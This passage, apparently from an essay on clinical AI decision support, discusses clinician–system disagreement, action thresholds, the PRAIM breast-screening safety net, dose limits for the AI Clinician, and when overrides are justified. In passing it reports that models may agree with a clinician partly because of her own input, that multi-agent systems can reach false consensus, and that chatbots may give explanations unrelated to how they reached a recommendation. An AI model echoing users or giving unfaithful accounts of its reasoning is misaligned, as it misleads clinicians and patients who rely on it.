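Chatbots make double counting especially easy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests that compare a language model's diagnosis before and after it receives a clinician's argument for a particular diagnosis. As the title suggests, a clinician's opinion can change the model's advice for better or worse. If a doctor types that she suspects pneumonia and the model agrees, it may be agreeing partly because of what she typed. Similarly, if a clinician follows Lange's suggestion to give the system her extra reasons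 and ask for a new assessment, she shouldn't count those reasons again when she weighs the new output.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines programs in which several AI agents discuss a case like a team of specialists. It advises clinicians not to treat repeated agreement among the agents as a second opinion. A later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the original material and contributes something new, such as evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

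### Why a clinician and a system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to find the source of a disagreement with an AI system before deciding how to respond. They reject four assumptions they find in the arguments for deferring, overriding and calling in a second clinician: that people should always resolve disagreements, that they should do so by deciding who has epistemic authority, that agreement is unproblematic, and that disagreement makes the clinician and the system opponents.

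They argue that not every disagreement needs resolving, because disagreement in science leads researchers to refine their theories, and early consensus in politics can exclude minorities. The comparison with science is loose, because scientists can leave a question open for decades, while Dr Parker has to treat her patient today. But she can choose a treatment without settling whether she or PE-TER was right, and change it if the patient gets worse.

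Pozzi and colleagues' objection to epistemic authority relies on Keren's definition, on which an authority's word is a reason to disregard other evidence. They think an AI output should rarely have this effect, because the clinician usually has to combine it with a lot of other information. They make an exception for systems that can stand alone, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease in images. They also think that giving this authority to the clinician wastes what the system could contribute. That doesn't follow if her authority covers only the final decision about what to do, because she can still take the system's output seriously when she makes it.

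On agreement, they repeat Jongsma and Sand's objection to the rule of disagreement. They also think clinician and system need not be opponents, because sources that track different indicators can complement each other.

They describe four reasons Dr Parker and PE-TER might disagree. They may have different evidence, since PE-TER might rely mainly on the CT scan, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is breathing and hear that he is afraid of anticoagulants. They may weigh the same evidence differently, perhaps because both know about the earlier bleeding but only Dr Parker thinks it matters much. They may differ about how much risk is acceptable, because there is no objective standard for this and a treatment's dangers can be judged only against its benefits. They may also differ about values, such as how important it is to the patient to avoid another bleed.

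The kind of disagreement suggests what to do next. If the system lacked a fact, Dr Parker can enter it or allow for it herself. If the disagreement is about values, she should ask the patient, because neither a second scan nor a better system will settle it. But PE-TER is opaque, so she may not be able to tell which kind of disagreement she has.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction about checking notes written by AI. Whether a note includes an emergency instruction has a right answer, so if people disagree, someone has made an error. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth recording. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, even three academic urologists using the same guidelines and transcripts reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings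 were meaningful.

Pozzi and colleagues also think disagreement can improve a clinician's reasoning. In the think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the AI display suggested giving one patient neither fluids nor vasopressors. One physician disagreed, considered why the patient might need vasopressors, and identified hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure caused by liver disease, as a possible diagnosis. The disagreement may have led the physician to a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, but a physician who was only looking for reasons to keep the original plan might have done the same.

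### The short course of anticoagulants

The short course that Pozzi and colleagues suggest for Dr Parker's patient could be a sensible use of the evidence or a compromise that suits nobody. A middle option is not automatically best when two sources disagree.

Suppose the clot has a probability *q* of causing serious harm if untreated. A full course of treatment prevents 90% of this harm but causes serious bleeding in 6% of patients like this one. A short course prevents 60% and causes serious bleeding in 2%. The figures are invented, and the table adds the two risks together as if serious bleeding and serious harm from the clot were equally bad.

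| Chance of harm from the clot if untreated (*q*) | Monitoring | Short course | Full course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **2.0%** | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 6% | 6.0% | **4.4%** | 6.6% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 10.0% | **8.0%** |

If Dr Parker initially puts *q* at 2%, she is right to prefer monitoring. If she then raises her estimate to something closer to 6% because of PE-TER's recommendation, the short course becomes the best option. She would be choosing it because her estimate has changed, not as a compromise with PE-TER.

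If the short course instead prevented only 30% of the harm and caused serious bleeding in 4% of patients, then at every value of *q* either monitoring or the full course would be safer. Choosing the short course would be a mistake, even though it lies between the two recommendations.

The patient's values can also change the answer. Suppose *q* is 6% and the original figures for the short course hold, but the patient considers a serious bleed twice as bad as serious harm from the clot. Monitoring then scores 6.0, the short course 6.4 and the full course 12.6, so monitoring is best again.

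A treatment recommendation alone is therefore hard to use as evidence. If PE-TER recommends the full course because it estimates a high risk from the clot, Dr Parker should probably raise her own estimate of that risk. But if it recommends the full course because it gives little weight to bleeding, she has learned nothing about the clot. If PE-TER reported the two risks separately, she could use its estimates and apply the patient's values herself.

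### Guidance for a clinician in a hurry

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every kind of disagreement. The clinician has to weigh the output in light of the context, the patient's condition, and her own knowledge and confidence. They leave more precise criteria to future research. In their earlier essay, Pozzi and Jongsma also left open which disagreements need resolving and whether to tell the patient about them.

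This advice is not much help to a busy clinician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist whose AI tool flags an apparently harmless thyroid cyst. She has to decide whether to biopsy it and then see her next patient. Pozzi and colleagues criticise guidelines on overrides for being vague, but their own advice is also vague. Following it also means losing the consistency of the statistical rules that Meehl studied.

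Pozzi and colleagues reject only a single protocol for all disagreements, however, so a hospital could still write a protocol for a particular task. For the pneumonia system, it could give clinicians a card showing that the probability of pneumonia is 50% after an alarm, or 23% if the patient has no fever. Doctors already use something similar for pulmonary embolism, the Wells score, which turns a few findings, such as a fast heartbeat or a previous clot, into a rough probability that helps them decide which test to order. Lange's four exceptions could also serve as a checklist, but clinicians would need the hospital's help to know whether a system has been making repeated errors.

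Developers could help too. In *Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial in the journal that published Pozzi and colleagues' article, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest that AI systems should display their uncertainty and indicate when a recommendation requires information that only the patient can give. Systems could also ask clinicians pointed questions about their reasoning. Starke and colleagues think such features would help clinicians treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. They add that overly cautious outputs can mislead when the evidence is very strong. Hurried clinicians would also have to read these warnings, and would soon stop doing so if they appeared on every output.

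Protocols and warnings are easier to design for pneumonia than for Dr Parker's decision, because a hospital can count how many flagged patients without fever turn out to have pneumonia. Dr Parker's decision depends partly on how much the patient fears another bleed, which a hospital can't know in advance, so a protocol for PE-TER would have to include time to ask the patient.

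## What "safety first" tells a clinician to do

A clinician who knows that a flagged patient has a 23% chance of pneumonia still has to decide whether that is high enough to prescribe antibiotics. Many would appeal to the principle of safety, which is to choose the action that best protects the patient from serious harm under uncertainty. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, doctors who all accept this principle do opposite things.

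An algorithm reports that a preterm baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, which begins some days after birth. Some physicians give antibiotics immediately to prevent the infection. Others wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects of antibiotics are acceptable only once they are certain the baby is infected. Treating early means giving antibiotics to some babies who would never have become ill, while waiting means treating some babies too late. Computational reliabilism might justify both groups in believing the prediction, but Durán and Jongsma think the clinical data can support either choice.

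Pozzi and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in the embolism case. Both choices are cautious, but PE-TER's full-dose anticoagulation protects the patient from the clot, while Dr Parker's close monitoring protects the patient from a serious bleed.

The principle does rule out some choices. Dr Parker shouldn't prescribe a drug that causes more bleeding than heparin and works less well against clots. She also shouldn't choose monitoring to save herself paperwork. But when each option reduces one serious harm and increases another, she needs to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

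### The action threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed a simple way to combine these two considerations. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment does more expected good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. This is the same as:

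*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating (Djulbegovic, 2014). The threshold is low for a safe drug that often saves lives and high for a dangerous drug that helps only a little.

Suppose the algorithm puts the baby's risk of sepsis at 15%, and 15 of every 100 babies with this score do develop it. In the table, unnecessary antibiotics count as one unit of harm. The numbers are illustrative.

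| *H*:*B* | Action threshold | Benefit to the 15 babies with sepsis | Harm to the 85 without it | Net effect of treating all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | 10% | 135 | 85 | +50, so treat |
| 1:3 | 25% | 45 | 85 | −40, so wait |

Physicians who accept the first ratio should give antibiotics, and those who accept the second should wait. Both groups can believe the algorithm and sincerely say they are putting safety first.

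They might even agree about how bad sepsis is. The physicians who wait still intend to treat the baby if symptoms appear, so *B* is only the benefit of treating now rather than later. Suppose both groups value treating an infected baby, compared with never treating it, at 30 units. If the first group thinks waiting for symptoms loses 30% of this benefit and the second thinks it loses only 10%, *B* is 9 for the first group and 3 for the second. They would then disagree about how quickly sepsis harms preterm babies, and researchers could help settle that question.

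### What a label hides

A system that reports a 15% risk leaves the choice of threshold to the physician, but one that reports only "high risk" or "low risk" has a threshold built in. This baby is high risk if the developer sets the threshold at 10% and low risk if it is 25%. A physician who sees "low risk" can't tell whether the system estimated 15% or 1%. If she defers to the label, she also accepts the developer's judgement of how harmful unnecessary antibiotics are, perhaps without realising that the developer had to make one.

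Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes this as the status quo. The doctor sees a recommendation but not the probability behind it or the threshold, which programmers often set. The article reports on a *Nature Medicine* commentary in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that the threshold should depend on the patient's values. Some patients would do almost anything to avoid a missed cancer, while others care more about staying out of hospital.

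Creel and her co-authors suggest that patients answer a short questionnaire before the examination, for example about whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. The doctor could then combine the answers with the system's probability to set a threshold for that patient. The system could also do this itself, but patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected designs that left the doctor out.

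The article's own examples show how easy it is to set a threshold too high. It gives 80% for recommending follow-up after a scan, and 90% for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the formula, an 80% threshold makes sense only if following up a healthy patient does four times as much harm as following up a patient with cancer does good. A 90% threshold requires nine times as much. Few people would think a biopsy does that much more harm than good. Radiologists in German breast screening recall women at much lower probabilities. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 15% of the women they recalled when working without AI had cancer.

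The questionnaire also has limits. A preterm baby can't fill it in, so parents and doctors have to judge the baby's interests. Adults who have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused harm, may not know how much they would mind it.

*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* makes another proposal, a "Values In the Model" label that would show hospitals which values a system already contains by documenting how it behaves in test cases that depend on value judgments. A hospital might learn that a system's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. This could help the hospital choose between products, though a doctor would still have to ask the individual patient what they value.

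Even a well-chosen threshold may need to change when a system moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect patients' care. The data from these sites differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. Without recalibration, a threshold that suited one site might have flagged too many or too few women at another.

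### Avoiding the worst outcome

Someone might object that putting safety first means avoiding the worst possible outcome rather than weighing harms. For the preterm baby, that outcome is presumably death from untreated sepsis, so on this view the physician should give antibiotics.

But a baby with a 1% or 0.1% risk of sepsis could also die of it. At 0.1%, physicians would treat a thousand babies so that one could receive antibiotics early. The rule in effect sets the threshold at zero, so the algorithm's output would make no difference. In the embolism case, the rule gives no clear answer, because both an untreated clot and a serious bleed can kill.

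The rule is easier to defend when nobody knows how far to trust the probabilities. A hospital that has just installed a sepsis system may not know whether 5% of its babies who score 5% are infected. If missing an infection would be far worse than giving a few unnecessary doses, its physicians could reasonably treat some babies whose scores fall slightly below the threshold. They would still be comparing the two harms, but allowing for a possible error in the score.

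### Choosing a step that can be undone

A clinician might instead prefer the action she can most easily reverse, but this doesn't clearly favour waiting. Dr Parker can't take back a dose of heparin, but she can stop the drug if the patient bleeds, just as she can start it later if she waits. Either plan is easy to change, but a fatal clot and a bleed into the brain are both permanent. The choice therefore depends on whether she would notice the harm soon enough to prevent most of it.

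A reversible step is most useful if it also provides information. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) add a diagnostic test to the choice between treating and not treating, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between, using the result to choose whether to treat.

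Suppose a quick blood test for sepsis has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and testing a baby, including the short delay, does a tenth as much harm as unnecessary antibiotics. If *H*:*B* is 1:9, physicians should test babies whose risk is between about 2% and 44%. If it is 1:3, the range is about 7% to 67%. A baby with a risk of 15% falls within both ranges, so physicians using either ratio should order the test, although without it they would disagree about whether to give antibiotics.

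A test this good would end much of the disagreement in Durán and Jongsma's example. In practice, a blood culture takes a day or more, which may be too long to leave an infected baby untreated. Doctors therefore often start antibiotics while they wait for the result, and stop if it is negative and the baby is well. Some healthy babies then get a short course of antibiotics instead of a long one.

### Waiting for proof

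Safety could also mean taking no risky action without proof that it is necessary. This reading fits the maxim "first, do no harm", which de Kok places at the heart of medical ethics in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*. The physicians who want to be certain of an infection before they give antibiotics come close to following this reading.

By the threshold formula, though, a physician who treats only when the probability of disease exceeds 95% must think unnecessary treatment is 19 times as bad as timely treatment is good. That is hard to believe about antibiotics for sepsis, unless waiting for symptoms does almost no harm to an infected baby.

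A defender could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, Dr Parker should worry more about a bleed caused by a drug she prescribed than about equally serious damage from a clot she left alone. That could justify giving extra weight to *H*. But a doctor has taken responsibility for her patient's health, and that includes the clot. In this case, the demand for proof also counts against both options, because the evidence on treating such small clots is mixed.

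Demanding proof is more reasonable when a hospital is deciding what to let a system do. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment comes from old records. It considers decision support appropriate for now but calls for stronger evidence before any system works unsupervised. Decision support lets doctors learn from the recommendations while limiting the damage a bad one could do. De Kok notes the usual objection that precaution may cause more harm overall by delaying a life-saving technology. A hospital should therefore also consider how many patients its current care is failing.

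### Acting on any alarm

The most cautious-sounding policy is to act if either the clinician or the system suspects disease. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1% have the disease. The system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the clinician has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Their errors are independent among people with the disease and among people without it.

| Rule for acting | Cases found, out of 100 | False alarms |
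|---|---|---|
| The clinician suspects disease | 80 | 495 |
| The system raises an alarm | 90 | 990 |
| Either of them does | 98 | about 1,436 |
| Both of them do | 72 | about 50 |

A clinician who acts on either alarm finds 18 more cases than the clinician would alone, but also acts on about 941 more false alarms, or roughly 52 for each extra case. This may be a good exchange if acting means a repeat blood test, but it almost certainly isn't if acting means surgery.

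A patient has a 1.9% chance of having the disease when only the system flags it, a 1.8% chance when only the clinician suspects it, and a 59% chance when the system flags it and the clinician suspects it too. For a treatment with an action threshold of 10%, the clinician should therefore treat only in the last case. If the system clears a patient she would have treated, she should withhold the treatment, even though this may feel less safe.

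These figures depend on the 1% prevalence. If prevalence were 20%, the probability after an alarm from the system alone would be 32%, and acting on either alarm would make sense for many more treatments.

They also depend on how accurate the clinician and the system are. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram, using 115,973 mammograms and 39 months of follow-up. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the radiologist. Again assuming 1% prevalence and independent errors, acting whenever either one raised an alarm would increase the number of cancers found per 10,000 mammograms from 44 to 74 and the number of false alarms from 475 to about 1,012, or only 18 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.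 In practice, the two would share some errors, so the rule would probably find fewer extra cancers and raise fewer extra false alarms.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reviews two sepsis alert systems that use patients' electronic records, including the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. An independent evaluation of the Epic model found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. A hospital that treated every patient the model flagged would treat about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it, and would still need another way to find two-thirds of the cases. But 12% is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, so a low predictive value alone doesn't show that doctors should ignore an alert.

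The other system, TREWS, has better evidence. In a study of over 590,000 patient encounters, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. But clinicians chose which alerts to address, and the patients whose alerts they didn't address may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't show that acting on every alert would save lives. Frequent false alarms could also lead clinicians to ignore the true ones. In the table of 10,000 people, about 15 of every 16 alarms from the either-alarm rule are false.

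### A safety net in German breast screening

Breast screening programmes have tested a milder version of the either-alarm rule, in which the system's alarm leads to a second look. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes adding an AI system to the usual two radiologists. Any mammogram the system flagged went to a further human review before anyone recalled the woman. According to Eisemann and colleagues, this process found additional cancers, most of them aggressive.

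Eisemann and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists who read the mammograms used a viewer from the company Vara that includes a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the images without seeing any alert. If she finds nothing suspicious but the system rates the images as highly suspicious, the viewer marks the region and prompts her to reconsider. She can accept or reject the suggestion.

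| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The system rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had found nothing suspicious and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests found breast cancer | 204 |

About 38% of the women recalled through the safety net had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say the screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the safety net. If the radiologists had recalled every woman with an alert, they would have recalled another 1,692 women.

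The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the women flagged had cancer. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists should have recalled more of them. The rejections may have spared healthy women unnecessary tests or left cancers to grow.

Showing the alert after the radiologist had reached her own verdict probably made it more useful. Eisemann and colleagues think this order limits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The system also flagged only 1.5% of the women, compared with more than 10% of people in the 10,000-person example. At least 9% of the alerts that radiologists saw were for women with cancer, compared with 1.9% of the alarms from the system alone in that example.

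Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate hardly changed. These figures are adjusted because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred other software for images that the system hadn't marked as normal. Vara employees also co-wrote the study. The adjustment held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

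The extra detections also bring back the disagreement about which harm to avoid. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 women. Some of these growths would become invasive, but others would never harm the woman, and treating them exposes her to unnecessary surgery. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 0.4 per 1,000, which could be chance. A radiologist who fears missed cancers will see the safety net as a clear success, while one who worries about overdiagnosis will want to see whether fewer women develop invasive cancer later.

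### Limits on dangerous doses

A hospital or developer can also apply the principle of safety by restricting what a system can recommend, before a clinician sees any output. The AI Clinician, the research system for sepsis, learned from records of past treatment. If a few patients happened to survive an extreme dose, a system trained this way might learn that the dose works well.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explain how they tried to prevent this. The system sorts patients into 750 groups by their condition and can recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, so it can't recommend a dose that nobody has tried. Its recommendations can still be unusual. In 237 of the groups, 5% or less of the recorded decisions matched the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues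 stress that the system is far from ready to direct drug doses for patients.

This restriction also assumes that what doctors often do is reasonably safe. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazardous decisions with clinical experts and counted how often doctors had made them in a large set of intensive care records.

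| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Share of such cases in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

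Each hazard has a numerical cut-off. For example, the second applies if a patient's mean arterial pressure is above 95 mmHg and the vasopressor dose is above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Some of the doctors' decisions may have been justified, because the records probably include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat, and patients with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did worse after these decisions.

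They then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The original version had learned only from rewards that depended on whether patients were alive after 90 days. Doctors had made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 places in the records. The original system recommended one at 20,079 of these places and the retrained system at 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

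This is an improvement, but the retrained system still recommended a hazardous decision almost 19,000 times. A penalty doesn't rule out such a recommendation, because the expected reward can outweigh it. To rule these recommendations out, developers would need a separate check that blocks every recommendation beyond the cut-offs. That would protect patients even when a hurried clinician doesn't notice that a dose is dangerous.

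A hard limit will sometimes block the right treatment, such as a high vasopressor dose for the patient with a brain haemorrhage. This matters less if the limit applies only to the system, because the clinician could still prescribe the dose herself, knowing that she was making an exception. Setting the cut-offs also requires judgment, since there is no agreed definition of dangerously low or high blood pressure. Two of the four hazards are failures to treat, which a limit on maximum doses would not prevent, so the check would also have to warn the clinician when the system recommended too little.

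### When safety favours following the output

A clinician who puts safety first should be quick to follow an output if the action, such as a second look at a mammogram, does little harm and might prevent a lot. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination that triggered the safety net, so reconsidering after each alert was clearly worthwhile, although fewer than one in ten alerts led to a cancer diagnosis and the same alert would be a poor reason to operate.

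Safety can also favour following an all-clear. The viewer in PRAIM tagged the images of 154,891 women in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of them and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 2.7 recalls prompted by the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

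Those 20 women would have had good reason to object, and follow-up may reveal other cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed. But 1,885 women without cancer had further tests because a radiologist overrode a "normal" tag. Whether the extra caution made screening safer depends on how harmful those tests were compared with finding a cancer later.

The system's all-clears and alerts were both useful partly because Vara trained a separate model for each. Vara designed the all-clear model for high sensitivity, so that few cancers would be tagged as normal, and the alert model for high specificity, so that few healthy women would trigger an alert. Most systems use one threshold for both. If it is low, the clinician can usually rely on an all-clear but should check an alert before doing anything drastic. A higher threshold makes alerts more reliable and all-clears less so.

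The case for following the output is weakest when the recommended action could itself cause serious harm and the clinician can't see how the system weighed that harm, as with PE-TER's recommendation. On the invented figures used earlier, for a patient who considers a bleed and the clot's harm equally bad, the full course is safer than monitoring only if the untreated clot has more than a 6.7% chance of causing serious harm. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 13.3%. If PE-TER estimated the chance at 10%, the full course would be safer than monitoring for the first patient but more dangerous for the second.

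## Which reasons justify an override

Dr Parker has a good reason to override PE-TER if her patient fears a bleed much more than a clot. She may also have a good reason if she has a fact that the system lacks, if the patient is unlike those its developers tested it on, if the data or the recommendation looks wrong, or if her experience leads her to disagree. But these reasons are easy to misuse, because a clinician who simply dislikes a recommendation can nearly always find one to cite.

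### A fact the system lacks

Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives him a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then override the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in its data.

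Similarly, a system might predict that a patient will recover well at home after an operation and recommend discharging him, when the clinician has just heard that his wife, who was going to look after him, is in hospital herself. The clinician should keep him in, however good the system's record.

Both facts are easy to check and nearly settle the question. Clinicians go wrong when they give the same weight to facts that are neither easy to check nor nearly decisive. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in a 1989 paper, quoted on the website CogSci Summaries, that "when operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'." Suppose a clinician makes ten overrides because of facts as decisive as a broken leg and is right nine times. Encouraged, she makes 50 more because of facts that merely seem important, such as a patient looking frail, and is right 20 times. The first ten overrides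 produce a net gain of eight correct answers and the next 50 a net loss of ten, so she would have done better never to override.

Extra information often helps clinicians less than they expect. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed comparisons in which clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and found no evidence that they predicted better. Meehl's later preface to his own book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, put the share of studies that favoured the clinicians at no more than 5%, which is below the range Grove and colleagues reported. If clinicians often had decisive facts and used them well, they would have outperformed the formulas more often.

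In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra suggests that doctors compare the system's output with their own reading of the same data before considering facts the system doesn't have. A doctor screening for lung cancer, for example, would first form a view from the CT scan alone and compare it with the output, and only then consider the patient's family history and habits. This would stop her from using the family history to defend a misreading of the scan. It is hard in practice, because a doctor who already knows that the patient smokes can't read the scan as if she didn't know.

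### A patient unlike those in the tests

A system's record is evidence of how well it works on patients like those in its tests. If developers tested a chest X-ray system only on adults and it reports an enlarged heart in a baby, the clinician has good reason to doubt the finding, because babies have a large thymus gland that can make the heart look bigger than it is. Gaps in testing like this are probably common. According to Mishra, most studies of AI for medical imaging used old data, and few tested the system on patients from another region or period.

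An obvious way to abuse overrides is to justify them by saying that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport came close to this when he argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose the gun with one bullet over the gun with five, although the event is unique.

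A clinician who relies on this reason should therefore be able to name a difference that could plausibly make the system less accurate. That difference is a reason to give the output less weight, but it doesn't show that her own view is right. She may have seen as few patients of this kind as the system's developers did.

### Faulty data and implausible answers

A system warns that a patient may be bleeding internally after her haemoglobin reading falls sharply. A nurse mentions that someone took the blood from the arm with the drip, which can dilute the sample. The patient could still be bleeding, but the warning is now weak evidence of it, and a fresh sample from the other arm would help show whether her haemoglobin has really fallen.

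Sometimes the data look fine but the output makes no physiological sense. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) advises intensive care doctors to reject an output if it is mechanistically implausible, ignores a critical missing fact or conflicts with what they find at the bedside. When a system recommends more fluid, for example, the doctor should ask what mechanism the recommendation assumes, which data support it, and how it would change if the heart scan or urine output were different. If the system is opaque, she has to work out the mechanism herself. A chatbot will generate answers to these questions, but they may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the recommendation.

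Doctors can easily mistake a surprising output for an impossible one. A recommendation to give a hundred times the usual dose is almost certainly an error, but a diagnosis that merely conflicts with the doctor's theory may be correct. Theories that sound convincing can also be dangerous, as doctors learned from the rhythm-suppressing drugs that killed heart attack survivors. Réa-Neto and Vieira themselves say that nobody has formally evaluated how much a check for plausible mechanisms helps with diagnosis.

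Pozzi and colleagues use an accident outside medicine to warn about overrides. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overruled a computerised safety system that had stopped a rollercoaster called the Smiler. They thought the system was faulty, but it had detected a stationary car on the track that they did not know about. The resulting crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of similar harm from overriding medical AI, though they think researchers have hardly looked for it.

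### The patient wants something else

Dr Parker's patient has told her he is worried about anticoagulants. If he understands both risks and prefers monitoring, she can override PE-TER without claiming it is wrong.

She could misuse this reason by guessing at his wishes or by reading her own opinion into his worry. His fear may also rest on a misunderstanding, for instance if his earlier bleed happened on a much higher dose. She should explain the risks of both plans and ask a neutral question, such as which outcome worries him most, rather than a leading one like "You don't want blood thinners again, do you?"

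Pozzi and colleagues think this kind of disagreement also creates a duty to be open with the patient. Dr Parker agrees with PE-TER's finding that there is a clot, so she has to tell the patient about it even if she decides not to treat it. It would make sense to tell him what PE-TER recommended too, since he can't choose an option he doesn't know about.

### A feeling that something is wrong

Experienced clinicians sometimes sense that a patient is ill before they can say why. Bjerring and Busch allow that such know-how may override the output of a superior system. But they say only, in a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, that this know-how may help explain how a practitioner "can be excused" for not following the output. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats the trained clinical eye as a lesser source of knowledge. They think the deference argument undervalues what clinicians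 learn from years of caring for patients.

The word "excused" matters because an excuse is weaker than a justification. A driver who speeds because her speedometer is broken has an excuse, while one who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital may have a justification. A doctor who overrides on instinct may have done the right thing if tacit knowledge is evidence, but if it is only an excuse, she has done the wrong thing and deserves little blame for it.

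Researchers in Belgium tested whether instinct is evidence by asking primary care doctors to record any gut feeling that something was wrong with a child. The doctors judged on clinical grounds that 3,369 children did not have a serious illness, but six of these children turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling for two of the six and for 44 of the other children. The rate of serious infection was therefore about 4% among children who prompted a gut feeling, compared with about 0.2% in the whole group.

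This supports Pozzi and colleagues' view that instinct can be evidence. However, 44 of the 46 feelings were false alarms, so a feeling like this is a good reason to examine a child again but not to start a risky treatment. The doctors also worked without AI, so the study can't show whether instinct adds anything once a good system has assessed the child. Bjerring and Busch could accept that instinct is evidence and still think it too weak to outweigh the output of a much better system.

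Instinct is also the easiest reason to misuse, because nobody else can check it and a doctor may mistake her annoyance at being contradicted for insight. She can guard against this by writing down her instinct before she sees the output and later checking whether it was right.

### Doubting an output and declining to act on it

Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing an output and acting on it also applies to overrides. A contaminated blood sample is a reason to doubt the output, whatever the patient wants. His fear of bleeding is a reason not to act on the output, even though it doesn't make his clot any less dangerous. The two kinds of reason also call for different next steps.

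| Reason for the override | What it counts against | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact the system lacks | Usually believing the output, sometimes acting on it | Enter the fact and run the system again, or allow for it |
| A patient unlike those in the tests | Believing it | Rely on other evidence and tell the hospital about the gap |
| Faulty data | Believing it | Repeat the measurement |
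| An implausible output | Believing it | Look for the error before rejecting the output |
| The patient's values | Acting on it | Explain the risks and agree on a plan |
| The clinician's experience | Either | Examine the patient again |

Suppose a model estimates that a preterm baby has a 15% risk of sepsis. A doctor who thinks the estimate is wrong may go back to routine checks, but one who believes it and withholds antibiotics because of their side effects should check the baby more often.

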